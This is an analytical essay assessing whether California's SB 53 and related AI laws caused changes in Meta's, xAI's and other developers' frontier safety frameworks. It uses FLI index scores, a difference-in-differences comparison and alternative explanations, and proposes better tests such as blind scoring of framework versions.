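Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's bulletin. Companies then had 94 days to prepare before the law took effect. FLI stopped collecting evidence for its Winter 2025 index 40 days into that period, so its "before" scores may already include some preparation for the law. A before-and-after comparison would miss any such early effect because it assumes that the law did nothing until it took effect.

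Economists call this an anticipation effect. Suppose that SB 53 eventually raised a company's score by 0.4 points, but 0.3 of that came before the baseline. A comparison of the two editions would find a gain of only 0.1 and understate the law's effect. A comparison can also overstate it. If a company has a new framework ready in October but holds it until the law takes effect in January, the comparison would count work the company had already done as an effect of the law.

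An earlier baseline helps with the first problem, but it is hard to find one from before companies expected regulation. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, the EU enacted the AI Act in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit. California's legislature passed a stricter bill than SB 53 that year, and Newsom vetoed it in September. Companies that published a framework in February 2025 knew that Europe would soon regulate them and that California might, so even the Seoul frameworks may not have been entirely voluntary.

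An early baseline also leaves more time for unrelated events to affect the scores. Between Summer 2025 and Summer 2026, Meta changed its strategy and xAI changed owners.

### Comparing covered and uncovered developers

Difference-in-differences is meant to remove the effect of anything that influenced all developers equally. It subtracts the change among developers a law doesn't cover from the change among those it does. If FLI's panel had become stricter with all companies by the same amount, the subtraction would cancel that out.

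SB 53 probably covers Meta and xAI, and it probably doesn't cover Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Between the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, the average changes were:

Covered: (0.22 − 0.52) ÷ 2 = −0.15

Not covered: (−0.24 − 0.55 − 0.11) ÷ 3 = −0.30

Estimated effect: −0.15 − (−0.30) = +0.15

Taken literally, this comparison implies that SB 53 left the scores of Meta and xAI 0.15 points higher than they would otherwise have been, half the distance between a D and a D+. The covered developers' scores still fell on average, but by less than those of developers the law doesn't cover.

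The estimate is nearly useless, though, because it averages one company that improved with another that got much worse. The table gives the estimate under other reasonable choices.

| Calculation | Change, covered | Change, not covered | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five companies | −0.15 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Without xAI | +0.22 | −0.30 | +0.52 |
| Without Meta | −0.52 | −0.30 | −0.22 |
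| Without DeepSeek | −0.15 | −0.18 | +0.03 |
| With the top three added to the covered group | −0.08 | −0.30 | +0.22 |
| With Meta counted as not covered | −0.52 | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| From Summer 2025 instead of Winter 2025 (without Alibaba Cloud) | −0.16 | +0.18 | −0.34 |

Dropping xAI more than triples the estimate, and dropping Meta makes it negative, so excluding a single company could make the result favor either supporters or opponents of the law.

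One row counts Meta as not covered because its coverage is in doubt. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above SB 53's compute threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and CSIS inferred that the law would in practice cover only those two companies. This is probably too narrow, since developers rarely disclose their training compute and Anthropic also published a framework to comply with SB 53. But if CSIS is right about Meta, the only one of the five companies that improved belongs in the comparison group.

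The +0.15 estimate can be tested by repeating the calculation with each possible pair of the five companies labelled "covered". Three of the ten pairs, including the real one, give an estimate of at least +0.15, so the result would not be surprising if the law had no effect. Even the largest of the ten estimates would come up by chance one time in ten, so this test can't meet the usual 5% standard of statistical significance with only five companies.

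#### Why the Chinese developers are a poor comparison

Difference-in-differences requires the two groups' scores to have moved in parallel before the law, and they didn't. From Summer to Winter 2025, before SB 53 took effect, the average score of Meta and xAI barely changed (−0.01), while that of Z.ai and DeepSeek rose by 0.58. Applying the method to those months would give an effect of −0.59 points for a law that wasn't yet in effect, about four times the size of the estimate for the months when it was.

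Chinese developers also had to follow AI rules, so they don't serve as an example of companies without them. The Future of Life Institute warned in Summer 2025 that its index scores companies on self-governance and information sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It added that China already regulated advanced AI, so companies there relied less on policies of their own. China also kept changing its rules, and in 2025 it issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which Bengio and colleagues list with the EU's Code as a new approach.

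European law further complicates the comparison. If Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba offered their newest models in Europe, and those models passed the EU's lower compute threshold, the EU's duties applied to these companies as well as to Meta and xAI. The calculation could then miss any effect that European law had on both groups.

FLI's stricter marking probably biases the estimate in the law's favour, because it seems to have lowered the Chinese developers' scores more than Meta's. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes only the effects that are equal for both.

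Smaller companies with published frameworks would make a better comparison. In December 2025, METR gave a date of last update for only four of the twelve companies on its list: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It gave none for G42, Cohere, Naver or Magic, whose models are probably too small for SB 53. This pattern is consistent with the laws prompting companies to revise their frameworks. But companies with more capable models have more reason to revise them anyway, and Anthropic was doing so in 2024. The list also omits Meta's minor update of July 2025, so it may be missing other updates.

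### What else changed at Meta

Meta's improvement has a good explanation that doesn't involve any law. Around July 2025 the company announced that it would pursue superintelligence and reorganized its AI work under new leaders. It published its second framework in the same weeks as it released Muse Spark, a closed model, and far from any date set by law. A company that runs its most capable model as a service is responsible for what the model does every day, so it has its own reasons to test and monitor the model more carefully.

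This could explain the restricted release, the long safety report and most of the new framework. It is a weaker explanation for Meta's promise to give authorities summaries of its assessments of internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to send such summaries to the state, and a company has little other reason to volunteer them.

Bad publicity may also have helped. In December 2025, a Fortune headline listed Meta first among companies with some of the worst grades on FLI's index. The article, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), reported that Meta was the only American company that hadn't answered FLI's survey. Meta answered the next one, but xAI, which the headline also named, stopped answering.

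Lawsuits are a weaker explanation for the changes. The verdict against Meta over children's safety gave the company no obvious reason to set thresholds for hacking or to look for signs that a model could escape control.

### What else changed at xAI

The merger with SpaceX in February 2026 could explain why nobody at xAI answered FLI's survey that spring. It might also explain why the June framework replaced audits by "risk owners" with legal and compliance reviews, as one would expect if a larger company's lawyers took over. It can't explain the December framework, which came out before the merger. If SB 53 did improve safety work at xAI, disruption from the merger could have kept the improvement from showing up in FLI's scores.

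The jump in AI capabilities in spring 2026 is the most likely reason for xAI's new concern about hacking. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. After that, developers of strong models could not easily argue that AI was no match for a professional hacker, and xAI stopped making that argument in June. The jump came too late to explain the framework Meta published in early April, but it could have influenced the tests of Muse Spark 1.1.

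Mythos also changed federal policy. The White House briefly considered a government review of the most capable models before release, then settled on a voluntary scheme in June. CSIS reports that around the same time, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, agreed with xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft to evaluate their models before release. If outsiders now test Grok more thoroughly, this agreement is at least as plausible a cause as SB 53, which only requires a company to disclose how much it used outside evaluators.

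Demand from customers could explain why xAI's model cards got longer, since the longer cards suit buyers better than regulators. xAI was marketing Grok 4.5 to businesses and seeking military contracts, and both kinds of buyers want to see test results. The scandal is enough to explain the limits on sexualized images, and the class action came too late to have prompted them.

Federal opposition to state AI laws discourages compliance. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws it considers burdensome. A company that expects SB 53 to be struck down or overridden has less reason to spend money complying with it. This might be why xAI removed its statement about complying with SB 53 in June. But xAI had published that statement in the same month as the president's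 order, so the threat didn't deter it at first.

### The four companies without frameworks

Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek changed much less. Mythos alarmed governments around the world, but by early June FLI had found no published framework at any of the four.

Mistral may not take the risks very seriously. The Future of Life Institute wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risk and at times dismiss it. That attitude would explain why Mistral publicly promised a framework but didn't publish one, and it suggests that the company won't do so until a law requires it.

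FLI criticized Z.ai and Alibaba for "complete passivity", meaning that they defer entirely to their government. If that is accurate, Chinese law would probably change their conduct much more than Californian law or another bad grade from FLI would.

### The case that the laws worked

The best evidence for the laws is xAI, because it had done so little without them. Before SB 53, it had weakened its draft framework, replacing a promise of outside tests of its safeguards with a statement by August that it "may" share unredacted documents with outside testers (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Competition, customers and conscience had not led xAI to make its December 2025 improvements, such as encrypting model weights, before SB 53 was about to take effect.

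Supporters of the laws can also argue that flat scores are a success. If the law stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments, as Anthropic argued in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), then scores would have fallen without it.

There is some evidence of such a decline before SB 53 applied. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that oversaw safety decisions. Version 3.0, released in 2025, replaced the names with an "appropriate governance function". It also made the threshold for automated AI research harder to measure, changing it from roughly a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress to a "substantial" acceleration over historical rates. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. SB 53 now requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks.

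But xAI's next version is a problem for this argument. In June 2026, xAI made cuts without explaining them in the document, which SB 53 is supposed to prevent.

### The case that the laws wrote down existing practice

One argument that the changes would have happened anyway is based on how these bills became law. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" passed. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and none of the newer state bills CSIS examined includes that requirement. Legislators also dropped independent audits from SB 53.

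In supporting SB 53, Anthropic said the law formalizes practices that "responsible labs already voluntarily follow". METR's count from December 2025 supports this, since all twelve published frameworks already covered deployment safeguards, accountability and updates, and eleven covered the security of model weights. A law that requires these measures can't change much at a company that already has them.

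Companies also influenced legislators. According to CSIS, largely the same companies commented on the European and American rules, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of the same experts worked on both. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, campaigned for California's vetoed bill and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. So when a company's framework resembles the law, the law's drafters may have copied the framework.

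This argument is strong for the leading developers and for the basic idea of a framework. It is weaker for xAI, because a rule that only describes what Anthropic already does can still require something new of a company that doesn't. But California's SB 53 covers few such companies. Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had the most to gain from a legal minimum, and the law probably applies to none of them.

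### Better tests

In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to tell whether the new rules would work. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most risk management in the industry as voluntary. Researchers will have more evidence as further duties take effect, but they could already learn more from the existing documents.

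#### Blind scoring of old and new frameworks

A company's score in FLI's index can change because the company changed or because the grading did. A panel could separate the two by scoring every version of a framework at the same time and by the same rules. It could use SaferAI's 65 criteria, which Stelling and colleagues designed to stay fixed while companies update their frameworks. The scorers should get the versions in random order, without company names, dates or references to any law, so that knowing a document is new or comes from xAI can't influence its score.

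Scoring Meta's three versions, xAI's four, and one each from G42, Cohere, Naver and Magic would require 11 × 65 = 715 judgements, which is manageable given that Stelling and colleagues made 780 for their study. If the four smaller companies have since revised their frameworks, the panel should score the new versions too, because they would show how frameworks change without SB 53.

The criteria also allow a comparison within a single document, which avoids the need to compare xAI with a company in Beijing. SB 53 requires a framework to cover subjects such as thresholds, the security of model weights and incident response. It doesn't require a company to search for unknown kinds of risk or to appoint an executive risk officer, both of which SaferAI scores. Suppose xAI's average rose by 10 percentage points on the subjects the law requires and by 3 points on the others. A new chief executive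 who cared more about safety would probably raise both averages, so the 7-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of the law's effect.

Blinding would be imperfect, because xAI's June framework uses so much of the European Code's vocabulary that an expert would guess its date. The panel could ask scorers to guess the company and year of each text, then check whether those who guessed correctly gave different scores. The criteria measure written commitments, so researchers would need other evidence of companies' conduct, such as the delay between a model's release and its safety report.

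#### Using the dates that are still to come

Several legal duties take effect on different dates, which makes their effects easier to distinguish from those of a product launch or a merger. Large developers must start filing disclosures in New York on 1 January 2027. The EU's duties extend to older models on 2 August 2027, and the Illinois rules on frameworks and audits begin on 1 January 2028. If each covered company adopts a practice shortly before the law requires it, and companies not covered don't, few other causes could explain the pattern.

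The Illinois audit should be the most informative, because few companies do anything like it now. SaferAI gave both Meta and xAI 10% for external audits. Competition and customers haven't pushed those scores much higher, so a sudden rise in 2027 or 2028 would suggest that the law caused it. Companies will prepare in advance, so researchers should measure changes from July 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed the law. They should also publish their predictions before the first of these dates, so that nobody can pick a convenient time window later.

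A company that crosses the revenue threshold would provide another test. If Mistral's revenue passes $500 million in 2026 and it trains a large enough model, SB 53 will require it to publish a framework in 2027. Mistral missed the Seoul deadline for publishing one and still has none, so if one appeared just as the legal duty began, that would be better evidence of the law's effect than anything in FLI's scores. If Mistral published one while still too small for the law to cover, SB 53 would be an unlikely cause.
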